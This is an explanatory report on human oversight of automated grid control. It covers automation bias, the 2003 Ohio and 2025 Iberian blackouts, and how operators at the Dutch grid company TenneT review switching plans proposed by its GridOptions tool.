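Oversight may be harder in control rooms than in the laboratory in one respect, because a good automated controller makes dangerous errors much less often than the machines in most experiments. Participants in experiments also know that someone is testing them, and their sessions end after an hour.

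Grid operators get more feedback than participants did in most of the experiments, but some of it is misleading. They see the line flows after each switching action but not what would have happened under a plan they rejected. If they accept a plan that would not survive the failure of a line, nothing goes wrong unless that line fails, so an operator could approve such plans for months and become more confident in the tool each time. Contingency analysis gives better feedback on these plans than experience does, because it calculates the consequences of failures that did not occur.

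Teamwork helps most if colleagues form their views separately. If two operators look at the same recommendation before they discuss it, they may make the same mistake. Few experiments test teams of operators with an AI system that gives wrong advice. The studies of TenneT's GridOptions do at least involve grid operators.

### Flawed systems and convenient scapegoats

According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), Ben Green drew on this kind of evidence in 2022 to argue that policies requiring human oversight assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, he argued, the policy not only fails to help but also does harm. It makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so a public agency adopts a system that it might otherwise have rejected. When the system injures someone, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch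 the error. Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of phrases such as "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

Green wrote about government algorithms, but the Commission's draft guidelines may contain a similar case from electricity. Under them, the operator's role can help keep an anomaly detector out of the high-risk class, even though nobody has tested whether the operator would catch the detector's errors.

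Green's argument does not show that companies should do without overseers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone, though there were signs that journals had favoured studies with this result. Green's argument is strongest against using an overseer as a substitute for testing the machine. A grid company that has tested its controller thoroughly and still keeps an operator on watch is not exploiting the loophole.

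Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies how people and automated systems share responsibility, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The EDPS review, which quotes Elish, describes how an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators found that the distraction had kept the driver from acting in time, but also that Uber's system had not done enough to ensure that the driver was paying attention. Such inattention was predictable from decades of research on vigilance.

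After a blackout, the controller's log might show that an operator approved the switching order that caused it. Investigators would also need to know how long the operator had to decide, how many other alarms were active and whether the screen showed the danger. The EDPS recommends looking into such causes, including why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage, and not only why the operator missed one.

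The review describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, with a case for each. It focuses on decisions about individuals, but some of the assumptions have obvious counterparts in a control room. The right-hand column gives hypothetical examples.

| Mistaken assumption | Case in the EDPS review | Counterpart on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | Two lines are out for maintenance when a storm disables a third |
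| The system will hand over when it is out of its depth | A British medical chatbot failed to recognise serious conditions | The controller keeps switching on the basis of a faulty voltage reading |
| Staff have the means to override it | Overworked Polish employment advisers had little guidance, and some managers prohibited overrides | The override exists, but operators have no rule for when to use it |
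| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer treatment tool | The company shortens testing because an operator will be watching |

### Training, authority and institutions

Of the remedies, training has the most direct experimental support. The EDPS cites process-control research in which people who experienced automation failures during training later showed less automation bias. Bainbridge proposed that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators get the least practice on the most reliable systems, so those systems may need the largest training budgets.

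Airports keep screeners alert with software that inserts fake images of weapons and other threats into X-ray pictures of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught the item. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get the feedback that most experiments lacked. Bainbridge warned against making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A control room could avoid that problem by revealing each planted error immediately.

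Designers can also change the order in which information appears. The EDPS suggests that people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as doctors do in some AI-assisted radiology. A planner preparing the next day's schedule would have time to do this, but an operator whose line will trip in three minutes would not.

People may oversee an AI system poorly even when they have authority and good information. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Control-room managers can reduce the pressure to do this by making clear that nobody will be penalised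 for a cautious override that proves unnecessary.

A second reviewer can catch some errors. In the EDPS's account, this reviewer can either check a colleague's decision or assess the same case without seeing that decision. Checking suits decisions that allow time for reflection. Separate assessment gives more independent judgements, and the EDPS recommends it for fast work such as air traffic control, if two people are available at once.

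*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relations among people than on one person's relation to a machine. Professionals learn by consulting colleagues and dealing with disagreement, and a confident answer on a screen may discourage them from doing so. Banks draws on sociology and studies of organisations, not on experiments in control rooms. A grid company could apply the argument by checking whether operators still discuss difficult switching plans with one another after it introduces an AI tool.

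The legal scholar Johann Laux would rely more on institutions. He proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken or biased. As the EDPS summarises the proposal, organisations would have to justify using a system at all and publish tests of how well its overseers perform. Overseers would serve limited terms and decide collectively within a narrow remit, and people could challenge the results in court. The EDPS adds regular external audits and, for some systems, public evaluation and approval before use.

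For a grid controller, this could mean that engineers outside the control room review its record every month and can tighten its limits. An outside auditor could test the operators with planted errors, and the regulator could see the results. Rotating the overseers would be harder, because few people know a particular grid well enough to replace them. Laux acknowledges that such institutions would not eliminate AI's risks, and they may fail if the organisation's norms are biased. These institutions also work over weeks or months, so an operator on the night shift would still have to deal with a bad switching order.

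## The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Iberia

Two large blackouts show how much time and information operators can have when a grid is failing. In August 2003, operators in Ohio had about an hour to prevent a collapse but did not know they needed to, because their alarm software had failed. In April 2025, operators in Spain had been managing the voltage all morning, but its final rise took little more than a minute, and they had to manually switch the equipment that could have countered it. AI caused neither blackout. The automatic equipment involved was conventional alarm software, protection relays and power-plant controls.

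### Ohio, 14 August 2003

An estimated 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power that afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost load at 61,800 MW and the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. Some areas had no power for four days.

The failure began at FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron. Investigators simulated the grid as it stood at 15:05, just before the first important line tripped, and found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 failures. The grid therefore met the N-1 criterion, and the investigators concluded that no electrical condition before that moment had directly caused the blackout.

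By then FirstEnergy's alarm software had been down for about 50 minutes. It had stalled soon after 14:14 while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind that event until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. At 14:41 the server running the software failed too. The control system automatically moved the server's programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Chart recorders kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

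Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms still did not work, but the staff did not check this with the control room.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltage is already sagging | Last valid alarm arrives |
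| 14:27 | A 345 kV line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility calls about it at 14:32; operators have no alarm and see no problem |
| 15:05 | First 345 kV line is lost, at 44% of its rated load | No alarm |
| 15:32 | Second line is lost, at 88% | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Third line is lost, at 93% of its emergency rating | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
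| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing | About now, the shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | Fourth line, Sammis–Star, trips | Operators have not declared an emergency or cut off any consumers |

The first three lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. After each loss, power moved to the remaining lines, and from 15:39 sixteen smaller lines began to fail. The Sammis–Star line had no fault, but its relay disconnected it because the relay could not distinguish an overload at low voltage from a short circuit. According to the task force, cutting off consumers could no longer have stopped the cascade once Sammis–Star had tripped. Relays elsewhere disconnected more lines in the same way, and by 16:12 the north-east had broken up into separate electrical islands.

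### What the operators could have known

The rest of FirstEnergy's control system generally kept collecting valid measurements. Operators who knew that the alarms had failed could have scanned the displays one by one, though slowly, or run a contingency analysis. The automatic version of that analysis had caused problems since 1995, so staff were supposed to run it by hand when they had doubts about the grid, but nobody consulted it that afternoon.

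The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), also called FirstEnergy at 14:32 and 15:19 about the line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator replied that without an alarm there was no problem. The Perry nuclear plant called three times from about 15:35, reporting voltage spikes and finally warning that its reactor might soon disconnect. The operators began to think that something was wrong, but they placed the problem on another company's grid. They were treating the absence of alarms as evidence that their own grid was sound, which is a form of automation bias, although the task force does not use the term.

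The organisation of the control room made it harder to connect these clues. Two operators worked across the hall from each other, kept separate handwritten logs, and rarely passed on what callers had told them. The room had no wall map of the grid. FirstEnergy's operators learned on the job and had never been through a major disturbance or practised one on a simulator.

MISO, an outside organisation, was also monitoring FirstEnergy's grid. Its analysis tool began to malfunction shortly after noon. According to IT World Canada, an engineer disabled the tool's automatic trigger to check the network by hand, then went to lunch without turning it back on. The tool's model then failed to account for a line that had tripped elsewhere. The tool produced no results when FirstEnergy lost its first line, and it did not work again until 15:41, just as the third line failed.

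*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a 2004 report by the industry's reliability council, NERC, lists among the causes the lack of any device to detect an alarm failure. In a very simple version of such a device, the alarm program sends a signal every few seconds, and a separate computer sounds a warning if the signal stops. Without one, operators who see no alarms cannot tell whether the grid is healthy or the alarm system has failed.

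The 2003 blackout is relevant to the Commission's decision to keep outage-warning tools out of the high-risk class. In Ohio, the harm came from warnings that never arrived. The other precautions, FirstEnergy's contingency analysis and MISO's monitoring, also failed to help that afternoon.

### What the task force recommended

The task force divided the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its grid, its operators did not know the grid's condition, it had not controlled tree growth near its lines, and the regional organisations could not give effective support. Fonseca (2004), in *IT Role Cited in Blackout*, counts 46 recommendations in the task force's report.

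The most important recommendation after the 2003 blackout was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, including one that required it to return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes of losing the first line. But NERC was a voluntary organisation and could not enforce its rules. Congress provided for mandatory standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

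The task force also called for better real-time tools and operator training, and for protecting operators from liability or retaliation if they cut off consumers under approved guidelines. That protection matters for any overseer whose safest action causes immediate, visible harm. An operator who blacks out part of Cleveland to save the rest of the region has to justify that outage without being able to point to the larger blackout it prevented.

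### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout also affected more than 50 million people. Power was out for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies, regulators and regional coordination centres, led by two people from unaffected companies in Austria and Hungary. The panel's final report appeared on 20 March 2026. The accompanying presentation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the blackout Europe's first caused by overvoltage.

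Voltages became more variable from about nine that morning. EPRI reports more than a hundred manual switching actions, mostly of reactors and lines, that affected the voltage. Shortly after noon the grid also began to oscillate, with generators in one region speeding up and slowing down against those in another, so that power surged back and forth between them. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

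Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the panel's presentation give the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation, at 0.63 cycles a second |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation, at 0.2 cycles a second |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points; large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
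| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The Granada trip came only 57 seconds after the voltage began to rise, and the last connection to France was lost 27 seconds later. The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect.

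### How a shunt reactor lowers voltage

A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The wires and the ground beneath them act as a long capacitor, which produces it, while the magnetic field around the current absorbs it. For each wire,

net reactive power ≈ B × V² − X × I²

where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are constants of the line. On a heavily loaded line the second term is large and the line absorbs reactive power. On a lightly loaded line it is small, so the line produces reactive power and pushes the voltage up. This is why reducing exports to calm the oscillations also made the voltage rise.

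A shunt reactor is a large coil connected between the line and earth. It absorbs some of the reactive power that the line produces. Engineers can estimate how far it lowers the voltage with a simple ratio:

fall in voltage ÷ voltage ≈ reactor size ÷ short-circuit strength

Short-circuit strength describes how firmly the surrounding grid holds the voltage at that substation. At a 400 kV substation with a strength of 10,000 megavolt-amperes, connecting a reactor that absorbs 150 megavars (the unit of reactive power) lowers the voltage by about 1.5%, or 6 kV. At a substation half as strong, the same reactor would lower it by about 12 kV. Operators therefore can't safely connect every reactor on a day when the voltage is unstable, because doing so could pull the voltage below its lower limit.

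Operators can connect or disconnect an ordinary reactor but not adjust it gradually. Power stations can continuously vary the reactive power they absorb, within their limits, which engineers call dynamic control. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission system operator, argued after the blackout that its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the dynamic control that certain power plants had to provide. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel also found that several conventional plants had not met the Spanish requirement to supply the expected reactive power in at least 75% of hours.

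### Why reactors were still disconnected

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier because the voltage fell during the oscillations and the reactors would have lowered it further. By the time the voltage began its final rise, they had to reconnect those reactors.

The panel concluded that manual switching took too long for operators to connect the remaining capacity before the cascade. Manuel Alcázar Ortega, an electrical engineer at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, reached the same conclusion in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*.

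In hindsight, the operators could have used the ten quieter minutes after the second oscillation to reconnect reactors. But the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within the normal range, and a third oscillation might have pulled it down again. According to pv magazine, the panel found that operators also could not see in real time how far the reactive power supplied by generators fell short of what the grid needed.

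### What automatic equipment did wrong

Spanish rules required renewable plants to operate at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed in a constant ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for every megawatt it produces. If plants with that setting reduced their output by 500 MW, they would absorb about 100 megavars less, even if the voltage was already too high.

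Protection equipment then disconnected generators to save them from damage. In some plants, engineers had set the threshold below the voltage the plant was supposed to withstand. In others, the equipment lacked the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Some devices measured the voltage inside the plant's own network instead of at its connection to the grid.

Even correct settings would have left a margin of at most 5 kV, because Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. With the 420 kV limit used in most of Continental Europe, the margin would have been 15 to 20 kV.

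Small rooftop solar installations also disconnected. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, showed that many inverters tripped as the voltage rose. Grid companies could not monitor or control most of these installations. When the panels stopped producing power, the buildings beneath them drew more from the grid.

Automatic load shedding, which is designed for a shortage of generation, started once the frequency fell, and the panel found that it worked as designed in both countries. Disconnecting consumers helps to balance supply and demand, but it also reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. EPRI warns that load shedding can therefore make an overvoltage worse. It may also disconnect solar panels on the same local circuits, removing generation that the grid needs. The direct-current link to France stayed at its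 fixed setting and kept exporting power from Spain until it disconnected at 12:33:24.

The overvoltage that helped to black out Spain and Portugal in 2025 was too short to count as a voltage violation on the European scale for classifying grid incidents, which requires one to last 30 seconds. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN* (2026), the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds.

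Investigators can describe the chain of events with confidence but cannot explain all the plant disconnections in it. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel's first report, in October 2025, could not explain the two trips near Badajoz. Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineer at the University of León, told Science Media Centre Spain that the owners of some plants said to the panel that they kept no records of earlier trips.

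### What the ENTSO-E panel recommends

Published accounts differ on how firmly the panel recommends automatic switching. In Power Magazine's summary, grid companies should control shunt reactors automatically instead of manually. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives a weaker version, in which grid companies should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The weaker wording lets them decide which reactors to automate and at what voltage. The panel's recommendations are voluntary.

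Several others deal with the automatic equipment that performed badly:

- Generators should use voltage control wherever possible, so that they absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises.
- Grid companies should check that protection settings match what the grid needs.
- Spain should apply the normal European limit of 420 kV.
- Load-shedding plans should take account of rapid changes in voltage and of local solar generation.

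The panel also wants grid companies to keep enough reactive power in reserve and let operators see that reserve in real time. Red Eléctrica replied that it "did not fail" and that Spain had already adopted or was adopting many of the recommendations. ENTSO-E states that the report does not assign legal responsibility, which is for national authorities to decide.

### Would faster automatic control have helped?

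The panel found that in 2025 operators could not connect the remaining shunt reactors quickly enough. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It is a reasonable inference that automatic switching of the reactors Spain already had would have provided enough.

An automatic switch could have waited ten seconds to confirm that the voltage was too high and still connected a reactor well before the Granada trip. Sweden's automatic switching in 2022 shows that such equipment can help in a real emergency. But a reactor lowers the voltage mainly in its own area, so reactors far from Granada and Badajoz would have been of limited use. Switches set to act at 420 kV would also have done nothing until the voltage passed that level.

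The delay needs careful design. The voltage rose and fell about every 1.6 seconds during the first oscillation and about every five seconds during the second. A switch that reacted to each peak could have repeatedly switched its reactor on and off, adding to the disturbance. One that waited a minute would have acted too late for the Granada trip. Engineers can test a range of delays in simulation, and a fixed rule may be all they need. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, described voltage control as "something we've been able to do for decades".

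Not every kind of additional automation would have helped. Some generators disconnected instantly, faster than any operator could have acted, and a short delay might have kept some of them connected. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* says the final report concluded that a larger reserve of spinning machinery would not have been enough to keep Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

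Investigators of the 2003 blackout simulated cutting off 1,500 MW of consumption around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57. They calculated that this would have reduced the load on the Sammis–Star line from 120% to 101% of its rating and raised the voltage at one end from 90.8% to 95.9% of normal. They concluded that the cut, whether made manually or automatically, could have averted the wider blackout. The 1,500 MW was about 2.4% of the load eventually lost.

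FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to cut consumption when voltage fell, though some other North American utilities did. Such a scheme would have worked without alarms or an alert operator if engineers had set it correctly. Its settings would have determined whether it cut enough consumption in time, and the simulation did not test them.

### Would a better picture have helped?

NERC's investigators found that FirstEnergy's operators did not correct the problem because they did not know about it. The second line failed about 26 minutes after the first, and the Sammis–Star line tripped an hour after the first. By the reaction-time calculation, a working alarm would have given the operators ample time to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. It is less certain that they would have chosen an effective action and carried it out.

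The task force's simulation shows what cutting 1,500 MW would have achieved, but not whether the operators could have done it in time. Events after 15:45 give some reason to doubt that they could. The operators then knew that their grid was in serious trouble, and they had about 20 minutes left to act, but they neither declared an emergency nor cut off consumers. They had little training for such a decision. FirstEnergy could disconnect only a few groups of consumers remotely and would have had to send crews to disconnect others.

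FirstEnergy's neighbours had better information but did not find an effective remedy either. At 15:35 AEP's staff saw that one of the lines they shared with FirstEnergy was overloaded and asked for a 350 MW reduction in power sales across the region. Investigators later found that this would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was serving local demand. The organisations also used different emergency limits for the Sammis–Star line. FirstEnergy's was 1,310 megavolt-amperes and its neighbours' was 1,076, so a flow of 1,200 would have appeared as an emergency only on the neighbours' screens.

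In Spain, a better display at 12:32 would probably have made little difference, because the operators would still have had less than a minute to choose reactors and connect them by hand. Better information earlier in the day could have helped more. If the operators had seen how little reactive power the generators were supplying, they might have asked for more or kept more reactors ready. The panel found that they lacked this information, but what they would have done with it is an inference.

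More than a hundred manual actions in one morning may also have changed the grid faster than contingency analysis could track. But EPRI notes that the published reports it reviewed did not document which tools Red Eléctrica's control room operators had or how well those tools performed. EPRI's sponsors own power plants and have an interest in directing attention to the grid company.

The best chance for people to intervene may have come the day before. EPRI reports that one generator became unavailable that night and was not replaced, and that the number of plants scheduled to control voltage on 28 April was the lowest of 2025. A planner who recognised the shortage could have ordered another plant to run and would have had hours to check the decision. Nobody has shown that one more plant would have prevented the blackout, but it could have begun absorbing reactive power as soon as the voltage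 rose, without waiting for an operator.

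## TenneT's GridOptions tool, which proposes plans to operators

In the evening, operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, check whether their lines can carry the next day's power flows. GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room, gives them a set of switching plans for relieving the overloads they expect. It cannot open or close a breaker itself, so a human is always in the loop. Because it searches for plans and does not learn from data, it is a borderline case under the AI Act's definition of AI.

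### The problem of choice

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the tool's first version, which covered nine substations in one part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Cheap land there has attracted solar parks, and power now flows in patterns that operators are not used to. Elsewhere in the Netherlands, too, TenneT has turned away new customers, postponed maintenance and spent more on redispatch. In Germany, congestion management cost €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026).

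Topology actions are cheap because they use equipment that the company already owns. But grid companies make minimal use of them, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), because the right topology for a given situation is hard to find. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues studied one congested day on part of the Dutch grid and had roughly 20,000 to 39,000 topologies to choose from in each hour. A plan specifies a topology for every hour, so the number of possible plans for that day has more than 100 digits.

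### How the search works

GridOptions first shortens the list of topologies by allowing at most three open busbar couplers (the switches that join two busbars in a substation) and rejecting any topology in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. For each remaining topology, it then uses a fast approximate calculation to estimate the line flows in every hour, both with everything in service and after each single failure.

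A second filter, which the developers call Tetris selection, keeps topologies that stay within limits for many hours in a row. It picks the longest-lasting one first, then adds one for the hour with the fewest options so far, and repeats this step until every hour has enough.

The program then strings these topologies together into plans and scores them on five objectives.

| What the search tries to keep low | Reason |
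|---|---|
| Line loading with everything in service | Lines must not overheat |
| Line loading after any single failure | The N-1 criterion |
| Number of times the topology changes in a day | Switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of error |
| Number of open busbar couplers | A more divided grid is more complicated to run |
| Amount of switching at each change | Fewer steps for operators to carry out |

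These objectives conflict, since the plan with the lowest loading may need the most switching. The program therefore gives each objective a weight and adds up the cost of a plan over the day. In simplified form,

cost = sum over all hours of (w₁ × normal loading + w₂ × loading after the worst failure + w₃ × change of topology + w₄ × open couplers + w₅ × amount of switching)

Suppose that changing to a new topology adds 20 penalty points to a plan and that the lower loading then removes 15 points an hour. The change is worthwhile if the new topology stays in place for at least two hours. If the weights raise the penalty for the same change to 65 points, the new topology has to stay for at least five hours. To find the plan with the fewest penalty points for one set of weights, the program uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. Each stop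 on the route is a topology at a certain hour. The program repeats this with many random sets of weights to collect plans that suit different priorities.

That still leaves far too many plans to show an operator. The program groups them by the substations they involve and keeps a few from each group: the best on each objective, the best on average, and some with very few changes. Usually about 20 to 30 plans remain. The grouping ensures that these plans involve different substations, which matters to operators. If a crew is working at one substation, for example, the operator can look for a plan that doesn't involve it.

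Finally, the commercial simulation software that TenneT uses in daily operations calculates the effects of these plans more accurately.

### What operators see

The dashboard shows the plans in a table. For each hour, the table gives the highest line loading with and without a failure, the number of substations operators would have to switch, and the number of couplers that would be open. Values above warning thresholds are marked in yellow and red. Operators first consider the default plan, which keeps all couplers closed, and they prefer it whenever it works. They can open any other plan to see the result of each simulated failure and view the altered substations in the same graphic style as in their control system.

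GridOptions offers the operator several plans rather than a single one to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that showing the evidence for and against several options makes use of operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, but their paper is conceptual and does not test it. An operator who always chose the plan with the fewest red cells would rely on the tool almost as much as one who always accepted a single recommendation.

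In its first deployment, GridOptions tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each new forecast instead of giving operators new plans every evening. The full search took too long, and Viebahn and colleagues feared that unfamiliar plans every day would overload operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. Engineers ran the full search separately on past days, discussed promising plans with the operators, and updated the shortlist at intervals such as once a month.

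This was a sensible compromise for human oversight. Operators had weeks to get to know a plan, and in the evening they only had to judge whether it suited the next day. But a fixed list may not contain the best plan for an unusual day, when operators are most likely to need help.

### Measured benefits and use

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20% compared with no switching. A line forecast to reach 115% of its limit would then reach between 92% and about 104%, so a 10% reduction would still leave it overloaded. They also found a significant improvement over the plans that operators often consider, but do not publish the figures for that comparison. The paper does not say how often operators carried out a proposed plan or how much redispatch this avoided.

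Topology changes saved the US power market run by MISO nearly $100 million between January and August 2026, according to *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion* (Howland, 2026). The federal regulator, FERC, has approved a similar approach for SPP, another American grid organisation.

The best account of how operators use GridOptions alongside their other tools is a master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025). Koster watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. The operators consulted GridOptions to compare its plans with their own judgement. Koster describes the tool as still early in development, and the observations are too few to show whether it improved decisions.

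TenneT was still working on topology planning in 2026. In June, Groeneveld and colleagues, some of whom work at TenneT, published a new search method for it. In April, the company announced ReFlow, a platform that makes standard grid security calculations at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

### Judging a plan without knowing how the search found it

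An operator can judge a switching plan without understanding Dijkstra's algorithm because its effect on the grid depends on physics, not on where the plan came from. A power-flow calculation starts from how the lines are connected and how much power enters and leaves the grid at each point. In the fast approximation that the search uses, the flow on a line is

flow ≈ (θ₁ − θ₂) ÷ x

Here θ₁ and θ₂ describe the timing of the alternating voltage at the two ends of the line, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Parallel paths have the same timing difference, so a path with twice the reactance carries half the power.

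Suppose one line has failed and 900 MW has to travel over two remaining paths, with reactances of 1 and 2. The first path carries 600 MW and the second 300 MW. If each can carry 500 MW, the first is at 120% of its limit. A plan proposes splitting a substation on the first path, which forces the current along a longer route and raises that path's reactance to 2. Each path then carries 450 MW, or 90% of its limit. An operator who calculates these flows gets the same result whether the plan came from the tool, a colleague or a guess.

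Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that grid engineers already check their own ideas by simulation. To oversee a tool like GridOptions, operators also need to know what the simulation covers and which plans the search may have left out.

### When the data are wrong

The simulation is independent of the search but uses the same data, so a bad plan will pass the check if the forecast is wrong.

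Koster saw such a forecast miss a congested line, whose loading rose to 110% of its limit. The operator looked for a backup plan but did not act yet, since operators sometimes accept such levels for a while. At 120%, an alarm confirmed that action was necessary. The operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither relieved the overload enough. Redispatch would have taken too long. A third simulation showed that isolating part of the grid would solve the problem but leave that part unable to survive another failure. The operator accepted that risk and ordered redispatch from two producers as a lasting remedy.

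The operator only then found the cause, a plant that was producing 70 MW after declaring an output of 0 MW for that period.

Simulation worked well in this case because the operator ran it on live measurements. It ruled out two inadequate plans and showed the drawback of the third. A simulation the evening before would have used the declared value of zero and missed the overload. Forecasts during the day came only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem was expected, so operators spent a lot of time comparing screens to find out.

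Leyli-abadi and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the features that GridOptions still needs. A plan that keeps a line at 99% of its limit looks acceptable, but if the forecast could be wrong by 5%, it might be worth taking an extra switching action to bring the loading down to 90%.

### What the calculation leaves out

Groeneveld and colleagues point out that a plan without overloads in the fast approximation may still have other problems. The approximation ignores voltage differences and losses, and does not show whether generators would stay in step after a fault or whether protection relays would work correctly in the new topology. The more accurate calculation at the end of the GridOptions search includes voltage, but the search does not optimize it. Viebahn and colleagues mention voltage and stability as possible future objectives.

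This matters because relieving an overload can create a different problem, as the Spanish operators found when they reduced flows and the voltage rose. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026) lists the conditions that a usable plan must meet, based on interviews with experts at European grid companies. These conditions include voltage stability and whether operators can carry out the plan in practice.

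### Better plans that nobody proposed

A simulation can show that a plan is safe but not that it is the best one available. Groeneveld and colleagues demonstrated this with real data from TenneT. For nearly every hour of the day they studied, the standard topology would have left at least one line overloaded after a failure, with loading peaking at 144% of the line's limit.

The researchers compared an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans, with an exact method that finds every best compromise among four objectives, given a fixed list of topologies and a maximum amount of switching. The exact method found plans with no overloads, some of which needed only one change of topology during the day. The evolutionary algorithm found no plans without overloads, even when run with several settings and 15 random starting points for each.

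An operator with only the evolutionary algorithm's plans could have checked every one correctly and still concluded that switching could not remove the overloads. TenneT might then have paid for redispatch it did not need. The researchers did not run GridOptions on the same day, so nobody knows whether it would have missed these plans too. Its random weights and preference for long-lasting topologies could make it miss some good plans.

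Once the line flows are available, the exact method takes less than three minutes. On the one day it has been tried so far, it found 83 different compromises, which operators could achieve through about 164 million plans. A person or program still has to choose which plans to show. The method also relies on the fast approximation.

### Too little time to check

Mussi and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide" for each action:

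last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose that an overloaded line will disconnect at 18:00 and an operator notices at 17:43. Redispatch that takes 90 minutes would be too late. Switching that takes five minutes must start by 17:55, which leaves 12 minutes to decide. If simulating and comparing a plan takes four minutes, the operator can consider three plans. Considering all 25 would take an hour and 40 minutes, which is feasible the evening before but not during an emergency.

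Faster computers solve only part of this problem. Before ReFlow, one of TenneT's European security checks took so long that its results were of limited use to operators. A tenfold increase in speed lets the software test more plans in the same time, but operators can't compare them ten times faster. Closer to real time, the program would have to select fewer plans to show operators, who would depend more on its selection.

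Planning earlier means relying on less accurate forecasts. Koster therefore favours the hours between the evening before and real time, when operators still have time to compare options and forecasts are more accurate.
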